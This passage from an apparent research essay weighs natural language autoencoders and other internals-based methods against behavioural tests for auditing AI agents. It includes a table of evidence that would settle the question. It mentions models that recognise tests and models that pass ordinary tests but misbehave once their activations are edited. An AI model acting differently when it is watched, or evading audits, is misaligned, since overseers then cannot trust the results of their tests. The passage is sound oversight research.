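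Explanations based on internals can be false too. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, in which a language model translates another model's activations into ordinary text. Yogesh points out, and Anthropic acknowledges, that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the translating model may describe things the activation doesn't contain. An auditor might read that a model was thinking about being tested when it was not. These explanations are useful for deciding what to test, but they would be a poor reason to trust an agent's work without testing it.

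### What evidence would decide the question

Researchers could test each of these disagreements. The table gives some results that would favour one side or the other.

| Question | Losing all study of internals would matter if … | It would matter little if … |
|---|---|---|
| Can people create the missing labels? | internal methods find failures in real models that methods developed on planted failures miss | behavioural methods developed on planted failures also catch failures that arise naturally |
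| Do behavioural methods keep working? | more models pass ordinary tests and then misbehave once researchers edit their activations | tests that models can't recognise reveal the same misbehaviour without any edit |
| Does understanding pay off late? | explanations of small models lead to better safety methods for large ones | years of further work produce no task on which the explanations help |
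| Do people need explanations of internals? | experts find more errors in agents' research with them than with test results and written reasoning alone | experts find as many errors without them, or false explanations mislead them |

Evidence in the middle column would not be enough to justify keeping autoencoders. They would also have to do better than probes, difference-in-means vectors and activation oracles, or find something those methods miss. They did neither with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is the clearest example so far of behavioural tests failing on a model in commercial use.

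A mistaken decision to drop autoencoders would also be easier to reverse. The designs are public, and training an autoencoder for a small model takes only hours, though training one for the largest models takes far more computing. Returning to model internals after abandoning them completely could be harder. A company can run a probe only if its systems read activations while the model works, and outside auditors can study activations only if the company gives them access. If agents stopped producing methods that use activations, companies would have less reason to maintain those systems or grant that access.
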